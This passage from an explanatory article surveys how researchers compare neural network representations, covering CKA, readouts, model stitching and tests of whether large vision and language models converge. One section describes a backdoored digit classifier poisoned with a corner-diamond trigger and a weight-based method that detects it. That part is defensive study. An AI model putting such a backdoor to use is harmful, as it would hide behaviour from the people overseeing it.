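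Common features also explain more variance than rare ones. In one experiment, some features were present in 50% of the inputs and others of equal difficulty in 10%. The network learned them all, but the rare ones explained less variance. Part of this gap comes from frequency alone. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it is present in half the inputs and 0.09 if it is present in a tenth, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if both moved the activations by the same amount.

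These imbalances can distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them by correlating the distances between inputs, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. Two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Easy features take the same form in every network, but networks may compute the same hard feature in different ways.

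Which features get the most variance depends on the network, the layer and the data, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that easy features always get more. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, usually give easy features more variance just before the output, but the layers that process the input sometimes give more to features that depend on more of the text. Simple image networks give colour more variance than shape. ResNets, a widely used design with shortcut connections between layers, give shape more variance in pictures of a single object, even though they learn colour first. In pictures of three objects, they give more variance to colour and texture.

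The training method also affects how much variance each feature has. When Lampinen and colleagues combined the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one.

### What variance does predict

Variance is a better guide to what later training will pick up. Lampinen and colleagues took a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature and trained new classifiers on its activations. The label depended equally on both features, but when both were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. We would expect this from the readouts of A and C, because gradient descent learns from large directions first. This is a reason to weight directions by variance when asking whether two layers would be equally good starting points for further training, although it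 doesn't determine whether the weights should follow CKA or Procrustes.

Variance is weaker evidence of what a network computes now. It is a good guide in linear networks with small weights, and high-variance directions in BERT carry more information than low-variance ones. It fails for the hard feature above and fails completely for a neuron with no outgoing connections.

Giving every direction the same weight wouldn't solve the problem. In the experiment with two features, the network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a measure that ignored variance would also give weight to all the other dimensions, which are noise with respect to the output. They also defend the high similarity between a network that computes both features and one that computes only the easy feature, because the two share a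 computation, though it would be a mistake to infer that they share all their computations.

Interventions can show whether a direction matters, but researchers have to choose which directions to test. They often find candidates with methods that favour high variance, such as principal component analysis or regression. A strong intervention along one direction can also mask the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues could avoid these problems because they had designed both features, but nobody has a full list of the features in a large language model.

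## Taking the weights from tasks and behaviour

Researchers may know what they want to use a layer for even if they can't list all its features. If they need to tell cats from dogs using its activations, they have a reason to give weight to species when comparing it with another layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA already take tasks into account, although neither formula includes one. Both compare what linear readouts can extract from two layers, averaged over many tasks.

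### Comparing two readouts of the same target

A target is a list of n numbers, one per input, that a readout should reproduce. For the four photographs, the target for species is (1, 1, −1, −1). The method fits the best readout of a target from each network, compares the two readouts' outputs, and averages the result over many targets.

Let X be a centred representation and z a target. The readout's weights w are those that maximise

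(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term is large when the output Xw follows the target. The second is a penalty, in which the matrix G sets how costly different weights are. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz, and the readout's output is

Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) X G⁻¹ Xᵀ.

The same steps for a second network Y give the output K_Y z. The inner product of the two outputs is zᵀK_Y K_X z. A single number equals its own trace, and moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged, so this is also tr(K_X zzᵀ K_Y). To average over targets, replace zzᵀ with its average, T:

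average similarity = tr(K_X T K_Y).

T is an n-by-n table whose entry for two inputs is large if the targets tend to give both inputs the same value. Dividing by √( tr(K_X T K_X) tr(K_Y T K_Y) ) gives a score with a maximum of 1.

### What the penalty does

Harvey and colleagues mostly use penalties of the form G = aC + bI, where C is the layer's covariance matrix, XᵀX/n. The number a sets the cost of a strong output, and b sets the cost of large weights. If T is the identity matrix, the familiar measures follow:

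- With a = 0, K_X is the Gram matrix up to scale, and the score is linear CKA.
- With b = 0, K_X is the projection onto the space that X spans, and the score is the mean squared CCA correlation for layers of equal size.
- With a = 1 and b above zero, the readout is ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small. The mean squared distance between the two outputs is then the square of a measure called GULP.

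When a target matches a principal direction with variance v, the readout returns the target multiplied by v/(av + b). For species, location and the third distinction in network A, these factors are 4, 1 and 0.25 under CKA's penalty with b = 1. They are all 1 under CCA's penalty, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 under GULP's with b = 1. These factors are the same as the earlier eigenvalue weights, which can therefore be interpreted as reflecting the penalty for reading out each feature.

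CKA's readouts are unusual because their penalty doesn't depend on the size of the output. For example, the readout for species in A returns 4 where the target is 1. This makes it unsuitable for prediction, so a high CKA doesn't mean that the best predictors from two layers agree.

Harvey and colleagues justify the penalty on large weights by the resources that a brain needs to build and maintain strong synapses. In an artificial network, a large weight takes no more resources than a small one. But if every neuron is slightly noisy, large weights amplify the noise, so weak features are harder to read. Noise is therefore a decent reason for some penalty of this kind, though it doesn't determine how large b should be relative to a.

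Procrustes distance isn't an average of this kind, but it limits one. Suppose both networks are scaled so that K_X and K_Y have trace 1, and let D be the mean squared distance between their readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small D. Conversely, the squared Procrustes distance is at most √(R × D), where R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y. If D is 0.01 and the difference involves two directions, the limit is 0.14. If the difference is spread evenly over 100 directions, the limit is 1, half of the largest possible value. Many small differences can therefore add up to a large Procrustes distance while D stays small.

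### Every target counts equally

Setting T to the identity means that a target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. One way to produce such targets is to toss a coin for each photograph and assign it 1 or −1, which makes all sixteen classes on Watanabe's complete list equally likely. The standard measures give every target the same weight, which is the premise of the ugly duckling theorem. This link to Watanabe is an inference from the formula that Harvey and colleagues don't make.

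To calculate the CKA of A and C this way, we fit a readout for each of the sixteen classes in both networks, with b = 1, and average the inner products of the outputs. The average is 3 for A with C, and 17.06 for either network with itself. Dividing 3 by 17.06 gives 0.176, as before.

The premise should make all networks equally similar, and with CCA's penalty it does, as long as the layers have full rank. K_X is then the centring matrix H for every network, as with whitened layers, so every pair scores 1. CKA avoids this only because it penalises reading low-variance features more heavily. Its unequal weights therefore come entirely from that penalty and reflect no judgement about which tasks matter.

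Counting only species, location and the third distinction, all equally, gives the same CKA score as coin tosses, because any n−1 perpendicular centred targets of equal length have the same effect as the complete list. This makes the premise less strange for four photographs. But few researchers could name even a hundred unrelated tasks of equal importance, and 10,000 images would require 9,999.

### Choosing the targets

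A researcher who cares about only some tasks can put only those into T. Suppose only species and location count, and they count equally. With CKA's penalty, the sum for A and C is 4×0.25 + 1×1 = 2. The sum for A with itself is 17 and for C with itself is 1.0625, so the score is 2/√(17 × 1.0625) = 0.471. Dropping one distinction from the targets raises the score from 0.176 to 0.471, although neither network has changed.

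| Targets, counted equally | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|
| All three distinctions (CKA) | 0.176 | 0.968 |
| Species and location | 0.471 | 0.970 |
| Species and the third distinction | 0.125 | 0.998 |
| Location and the third distinction | 0.471 | none: D encodes neither |
| Species only | 1 | 1 |
| Location only | 1 | none: D doesn't encode it |

The choice of targets can even reverse the order of C and D. Someone who picks the targets after seeing the scores can get anything from 0.125 to 1 for A and C, so researchers should fix the targets beforehand and explain their choice.

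Harvey and colleagues also sketch a way to avoid naming individual tasks. They draw targets at random, but so that similar inputs tend to get similar values. A setting limits how fast the values can change from one input to the next, and without that limit T becomes the identity again. But the method needs a measure of how similar the inputs are. For photographs, T could be based on similarity in species or in location, and the score would favour whichever was chosen. The weights on tasks then depend on which photographs count as similar, which is the question Watanabe's problem started from.

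We can also avoid averaging by taking the best or worst case over all targets of length one. The best case is the largest eigenvalue of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), and the worst case is the smallest. For A and D, among centred targets and with b = 1, the best case is 4 and the worst is 0. For A and C, every target gives exactly 1, because each distinction is weaker in one network by as much as it is stronger in the other. These values change if we rescale the activations, so they are hard to compare between pairs of networks.

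The worst case has a more serious flaw. If a layer has fewer than n−1 neurons, some centred target is perpendicular to everything the layer encodes, so the layer's readout for that target is zero. The worst case is then zero even when we compare a network with itself. To get a useful answer, we would have to exclude such targets, and so make the choice of targets we were trying to avoid.

### A fixed set of categories

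Sometimes the task is obvious. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared image classifiers with recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They used the same 3,200 images for the monkeys and the networks, in eight categories such as faces, cars and chairs. For each pair of categories, the researchers found the direction that best separates them in each system and recorded each image's position along it. They then correlated these positions between systems, separately for the images in each category, so two systems can't score highly merely because both separate faces from cars.

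The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. The average correlation between a monkey and a network was 0.29, across 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. An earlier ranking, Brain-Score, showed the opposite trend, up to a point.

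This measure gives weight only to what separates the eight categories. It suits the study of how animals and networks recognise objects, but two systems could score as similar while representing texture or position completely differently. Variance still affects the measure, because Qian and colleagues first reduced each representation to the 25 principal directions with the most variance. They report that the results are robust to this step.

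### Joining two networks

A network's own later layers can determine what counts, in place of a named target. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network (the front) to the later layers of another (the end) through a small trained map, usually a linear transformation plus a constant. Both networks stay frozen while the map trains. If the joined network works about as well as the network that supplied the end, the front provides what the later layers need.

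A feature gets no weight here just for having high variance. A can replace C without loss, because a linear map turns one into the other. D can replace A only if A's later layers don't use location or the third distinction. This is closer than CKA to the measure of use we wanted, but the result depends on how the map is trained. Some researchers train it to produce the right labels or to reproduce the end network's outputs. Others train it to match the end network's activations at the join. This minimises squared distances, so it again favours high-variance directions.

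Stitching can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2025 Smith and others showed that networks relying on quite different cues can be stitched together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained the front network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the category. On ordinary images it did barely better than guessing. But when they stitched its deep layers to a normal classifier, using images with the pixel, the two looked very similar. The front network could identify the label "cat" from the pixel, and the map only had to turn this into the activations that the end network normally has for cats.

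Their remedy uses pairs of inputs that produce nearly the same activations in the front. They start from random noise and adjust it until the front's activations almost match those for a real image. The end network may process the resulting picture very differently from the original. They then train the map on these pictures so that the joined network's response to each one matches the end network's own, and test it on real images. If the two networks are insensitive to different changes in the input, no map can match these responses well. With the pixel-trained front, similarity quickly fell to chance.

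Unlike ordinary stitching, the new method also stopped the map from exploiting pixel cues that were absent from both networks' training data. It detected differences between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors), although earlier stitching work had found the two kinds similar.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for functional similarity, so they judged the method by whether its results matched the intuition that a network that relies on a coloured pixel should count as different from one that recognises cats. That intuition is right if the question is whether two networks use the same evidence. Ordinary stitching would be more useful to an engineer who only wants to swap one component for another, on images that contain the pixel. The paper's experiments cover only image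 classifiers.

### Usable information

The type of map matters as much as its training. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, include it in their definition of usable information. The researcher first chooses a predictive family, which is the set of allowed predictors, such as all linear readouts. The usable information in a layer about a task is how much the layer reduces the lowest loss that any predictor in the family can achieve.

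When the end network and the set of allowed maps are fixed, the usable information that the front lacks is the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of the original, or zero if stitching improves the loss. Stitching in one direction is therefore not enough to show that two layers are alike. For example, A can supply everything D contains, but not vice versa. Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions and use the lower result.

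They also apply the idea to reconstructing one representation from another. The score is the share of variance that the best allowed map explains, again taking the worse direction. For the small networks this gives:

| Allowed maps | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection, with rescaling | 0.327 | 0.762 |
| Any linear map | 1 | 0.762 |

So A is more similar to D if we allow only rotation and rescaling, but more similar to C if we allow any linear map. Adding predictors to the allowed set never lowers the score. If we allowed every possible function, any two layers that give each input different activations would score 1, even if one of them had a single neuron with the arbitrary values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Nearly all networks would then be equally similar again.

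Almudévar and Ortega describe the choice of family as a freedom that lets researchers define "similar" for their application. There is often a good reason to choose a particular family. For example, linear maps are natural if the next layer starts with weighted sums. Choosing a family also gives researchers less freedom than setting each feature's weight separately, much as choosing a computer in advance did when program length determined the weights.

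The experiments cover 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. In the fully connected networks, CKA correlated closely with reconstruction by rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937), and SVCCA less closely (0.650). CKA may therefore be a good proxy for the reconstruction score across many ordinary layers, though the two differ for A and C, where CKA is 0.176 and the reconstruction score is 0.327.

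One of their results is that if two layers contain the same usable information about a detailed task, they also contain the same usable information about any simpler task that follows from it, provided the family allows the extra step of turning the detailed answer into the simpler one. For example, layers that are equivalent for identifying 100 kinds of object are also equivalent for sorting those objects into 20 broader groups. A researcher who is unsure which of several related tasks matters can therefore use the most detailed one. But the result holds only for exact equivalence, and the most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, for which every difference counts.

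### No measure wins every test

If tasks determine the right weights, different tests should favour different measures. Klabunde and colleagues found this with ReSi, their benchmark of 24 measures. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained differently, for example with random labels, misleading shortcuts or altered images. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network are less similar.

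Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs (data about items and the links between them). The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, a form of nearest-neighbour overlap. Results varied between tests even for one network. For BERT classifying film reviews, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in the predicted probabilities but at −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Results also varied between two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale the activations to a common size. They scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating BERT models by how random their training labels were.

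These tests are a better basis for choosing a measure than habit, but each one assumes a particular kind of similarity. Klabunde and colleagues say that there is no general ground truth. All the networks tested are classifiers, and most of the tests use only the last hidden layer.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, have since achieved the best results so far in several of ReSi's language and image settings. They turn each Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, and compare where two walks lead after t steps. Some versions combine several layers. For the simplest version of linear CKA, their formula implies that t steps raise every eigenvalue to the power t. With two steps, the score of A and C falls from 0.176 to 0.012. A measure can therefore do well on parts of the benchmark with weights even more unequal than CKA's, but this doesn't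 show that such weights are right in general.

### Comparing the computation itself

Stitching, readouts and CKA all use a sample of inputs, so they can miss differences that appear only on other inputs. A dangerous example is a backdoor, a rule that someone has trained into a network, such as "answer 9 whenever this mark appears". It has no visible effect on inputs without the mark.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare networks through their weights instead. Their method, tensor similarity, works for networks that multiply weighted sums together where ordinary networks apply functions such as ReLU. The output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, so its weights determine an exact formula. For two networks f and g, the similarity is

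E[f(x)·g(x)] / √( E[|f(x)|²] E[|g(x)|²] ),

where E is the average over inputs x whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The researchers calculate it directly from the weights, without running any inputs. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's.

They tested it on a classifier of house-number digits. During part of its training, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. This backdoor then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, they subtracted the average similarity between earlier and later versions of the network from the average similarity within each group. The gap was 0.09 when comparing outputs on clean images and 0.24 with tensor similarity, or 0.43 when tensor similarity was limited to the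 output for digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but this requires knowing about the diamond.

The measure still depends on a choice of inputs, the normal distribution, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call it data-free. For example, the similarity between the functions x and x + x³ is 0.853 if the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and above 0.999 if it is 0.1. For images, random inputs look like static, so the measure mostly reflects how networks respond to static. This is useful for finding unexpected behaviour, but two networks could agree on every real photograph and still get a low score. Most current language models aren't polynomials, so the method doesn't apply to them.

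For ReLU networks, *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the regions of input space where each neuron is active. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number doesn't change its region, so the measure gives no weight to the strength of a feature. The networks must have identical architectures. The measure estimates the regions from sampled data, so it can still miss behaviour outside the sample.

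Using a network's weights doesn't by itself produce a new standard of similarity. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict scores such as CKA, GULP and nearest-neighbour overlap from the weights of two models. This avoids running the models, but the predictions emphasise the same features as the scores used to train the network.

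Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models carry out a task by the same algorithm, without first working out what the algorithm is. They make variants of each model by altering components that have no effect on the task, then check how often a model's representation is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the other model. Their score, called congruity, is 0 if this always happens and 1 if it happens half the time, which means the models are as alike as two versions of the same algorithm.

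This is a clever way to set the weights. Differences in components the task doesn't need also appear between a model and its own variants, so they don't count as evidence that two models use different algorithms.

Sun and Toneva first tried it on models that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 models of each. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

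They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to complete such sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies.

The method still needs a task, a sample of inputs (200 sentences in the language test) and a way to identify which components the task uses. It also compares representations by how well a linear map turns one into the other, so the same algorithm could look different in two models if one encodes its steps nonlinearly. Two models that complete these sentences by the same algorithm may also use different algorithms for other tasks.

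## A test case: do large models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that capable models of every kind are coming to represent the world in the same way. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are partial records of one reality, so models trained on either should converge on the same statistical model of it as they get larger and learn more tasks. Three groups have since tested the claim with different measures and drawn different conclusions about many of the same models, and a fourth has tried to explain why.

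### The evidence from 1,024 captions

Vision models and language models can't receive the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model, and counted the pair as one input. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model's representation and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images.

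The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models. The highest score was 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. The choice of measure also mattered. As Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave*, Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA.

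Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and because larger models are more likely to find the best of them. They add that networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

But more training data doesn't always make networks' representations more similar. Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between the two representations. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions. It falls to zero when there are as many examples as dimensions, then rises to 0.5 with twice as many examples and 0.8 with five times as many. Nonlinear networks trained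 on real data showed a similar dip. Today's large models may be well past the dip, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis.

### Could the world supply the weights?

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain, and it suggests a possible answer to Watanabe. Models in this world learn to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of two observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

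log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each. The expression is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. The images then have the same statistics as the captions, so both models end up with the same centred Gram matrix. Nobody has to choose the weights, because a feature counts to the extent that it helps predict what occurs with what.

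But somebody, or something about the data, has to determine what counts as occurring together. If photographs count as occurring together when they were taken within the same minute, location will probably get a lot of weight, whereas species may get more if the photographs only have to be in the same pet owner's album.

The training objective affects the weights too. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of such learning, in which two learners see data from the same source but minimise different losses. With enough data, both put all the distances between inputs in the same order. But a squared distance D in one learner becomes

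2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the other, where t is a constant called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners have. The statistics of the world could therefore determine which inputs are closer together without determining by how much. Real networks agreed even less than this. Shi and colleagues also used the two losses to train networks on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs of networks with different losses failed their test of agreement on nearest neighbours.

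The assumption of one caption per image is also unrealistic. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that models can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information.

### What unrelated models would score

To judge a similarity score, we need to know what score unrelated models would get, which can be high with CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more alike.

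CKA rises with layer width even when the layers are unrelated. For two layers of unrelated random numbers with p neurons each, CKA on n inputs is about p/(p + n + 1), according to a formula cited in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for layers of 200 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 8,192, roughly the range of widths in the models at issue.

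Trained layers usually have lower chance scores than this, because a few directions carry most of their variance. If we shuffle the inputs of one network in every possible way, the average CKA is

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers. Watanabe's equal weighting explains this formula. Averaging a centred Gram matrix over all shuffles treats every pair of inputs alike, so the result is a multiple of H, the matrix that the complete list of features produces. The chance score is therefore one network's CKA with equal weighting multiplied by the other's. For networks A and C this is 0.734 × 0.734 = 0.538, so their actual score of 0.176 is well below chance. With only four photographs that means little, though. The 24 ways of shuffling C's photographs give scores from 0.176 to 1, and a sixth of them give exactly 1.

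Depth has a similar effect when researchers report the maximum over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs that could score highly by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

Null calibration corrects for both effects by judging a score against scores from shuffled pairs:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%.
2. Give each image a random caption from the set and recompute the score. Repeat this, say, 200 times. Shuffling leaves each model's own geometry intact and destroys only the pairing.
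3. Add the real score to the 200 shuffled ones, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold q.
4. If the real score s is above q, report (s − q)/(1 − q). Otherwise report zero.

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, while a perfect score stays at 1. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each repetition must apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again.

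The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes score it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n−1) regardless of layer width, so it needed much less correction. SVCCA, which weights all the directions it keeps equally, also lost its trend, so CKA's preference for strong directions can't be the whole explanation.

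*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore proposes an Aristotelian hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart inputs are. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, however, and the paper presents the result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not a disproof.

Another approach, bias-corrected CKA, changes the formula to remove the effect of the Gram matrix's diagonal entries. These entries compare each input with itself, so they are always large and make any two networks look alike. Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on image networks and recordings of people's brains, where measurements often far outnumber images. Ordinary CKA gave shuffled recordings almost the same score as correctly ordered ones, while the corrected version gave shuffled recordings a score of about zero. For correctly ordered recordings,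 the corrected version showed a small similarity with brain scans (fMRI) and none with magnetic recordings (MEG).

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimate of CKA from samples of inputs and neurons, even with this correction, is unbiased (exactly right on average). There is an unbiased estimate of a related measure, the squared distance between the two centred kernels. They bound the variance of that estimate in terms of 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where n is the number of inputs and p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of sampled neurons. The bound shrinks as any of these numbers grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. They also warn that shuffling can't make up for an unrepresentative sample of inputs.

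### From a thousand pairs to millions

Neighbour overlap remained after calibration, but it shrinks as the comparison set grows. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and looked for their ten nearest neighbours in much larger sets. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

In the small set, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may include rather dissimilar images because there is nothing closer. In the large set, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues took the closest 1% whatever the size of the set, the overlap stayed stable. Stronger language models showed more overlap when the closest 1% were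 compared, but not when only ten neighbours among a million pairs were.

Shi and colleagues reply that a larger set with the same number of neighbours compares the models at a finer scale. In their tests with photographs, increasing the set from 256 to 16,384 lowered the median overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. But scores for 10 and 100 neighbours stayed within 4% of each other when each number was the same share of its set.

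This explains part of the fall, and Koepke and colleagues say much the same about scale. But the fall also reflects a difference between the models, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 when the set grew in the same way. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad groupings and much less on fine detail. The score of 0.008 is thousands of times what chance would give, so calibrating it by subtracting chance hardly changes it, and doesn't show which kind of agreement matters more. That depends on the use. Agreement at the finest scale is necessary for finding near-duplicate images but not for checking whether both models group cats together.

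CKA makes convergence look stronger because it gives most of its weight to a few directions. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with long captions. CKA between a vision model and a language model was 83% to 92% of its value between two vision models, but for a rank correlation between the models' lists of distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Three principal directions carried 80% of CKA's weight. With only those three, the rank correlation between a vision and a language model was 0.75, and including the rest lowered it to 0.55. Including the weaker directions didn't lower the agreement between models of the same type, so they aren't just noise.

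Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest for fine detail, but one of their results fits this conclusion poorly. Within a single ImageNet category, the rank correlation reached 77% to 85% of its level for two vision models, a higher percentage than for the whole set.

They also found that newer language models no longer followed the upward trend when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Poor captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. On Wikipedia captions, neighbour overlap correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, both before and after calibration, and it was still 0.59 when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length.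 Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test.

Herbst and colleagues measured overlaps above 0.3 between vision and language models, much higher than the original 0.16, and about 0.5 between models of the same type. But they too used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their result concerns broad groupings. Weak directions seem to matter little at this scale. Keeping only the strongest principal directions, enough to explain 40% of the variance, left the overlap unchanged or slightly higher for most models.

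### Separating relations from distances

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways: it covers all pairs of inputs rather than only close ones, and it depends on the size of the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which difference explains the Aristotelian result. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which spans the whole set of inputs but ignores the size of distances. The tree is the set of n−1 links that connects all n inputs with the shortest total length. In network A, it links the two cats, the two dogs, and one cat with one dog. In network B, it also links the two cats and the two dogs, but the link between a cat and a dog is different, so A and B share two links out of three.

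Across 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, the share of common links grew with model size even after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree too. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp( −|ln(d/d′)| / c ),

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances, and c is a tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts 0.91 if c is 1, 0.39 if c is 0.1, and almost nothing if c is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the trees kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%. Stricter requirements are bound to lower the scores, so it is more informative that the growth with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, and much less on distances.

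The evidence for shared structure at the larger scale is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, as long as no two distances are equal. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, which suggests some shared structure at a larger scale, but it is unclear whether this grows with model size.

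### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that the groups disagree partly because their measures set different standards. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, this gives the following order:

| Agreement on | Follows from agreement on |
|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common scale (a CKA of 1) | All distances |
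| The order of all distances | All distances, up to a common scale |
| The nearest neighbours of every input | The order of all distances |
| The minimum spanning tree | The order of all distances |

The neighbours and the tree don't determine each other. On this view, no single score measures how similar two models are, and the set of criteria they meet describes what they share. The idealised models of Huh and colleagues meet the strongest criterion, but their evidence from real models concerns shared neighbours, one of the weaker criteria.

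The order is less helpful for imperfect scores, since a fairly high CKA doesn't guarantee any particular level of neighbour overlap. The order also can't explain the gap between vision and language models as just a stretching of distances. Shi and colleagues looked for a rule that would convert one model's distances into the other's while preserving their order. The best such rule explained barely more than a straight-line conversion did, so the models also differ in which inputs they place closer together.

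Shi and colleagues also question whether the calibrated CKA scores disprove global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the pair of layers with the highest chance level determines the threshold for a maximum over layers, even though that pair may not have the highest real score. Suppose a small language model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a maximum of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.25. Calibration changes these scores to 0.22 and 0.13, so the small model now appears more similar to the vision model than the large one does.

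Something like this happened with LLaMA-1, a family of language models. The rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models, was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. The trend largely disappeared in two other families and remained in a fourth, Pythia (0.93 before and 0.89 after). When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. This is good evidence that taking the maximum over layers contributed to the result. But they had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which they hadn't predicted. It is still unclear whether models converge globally.

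### A zero point is not a weighting

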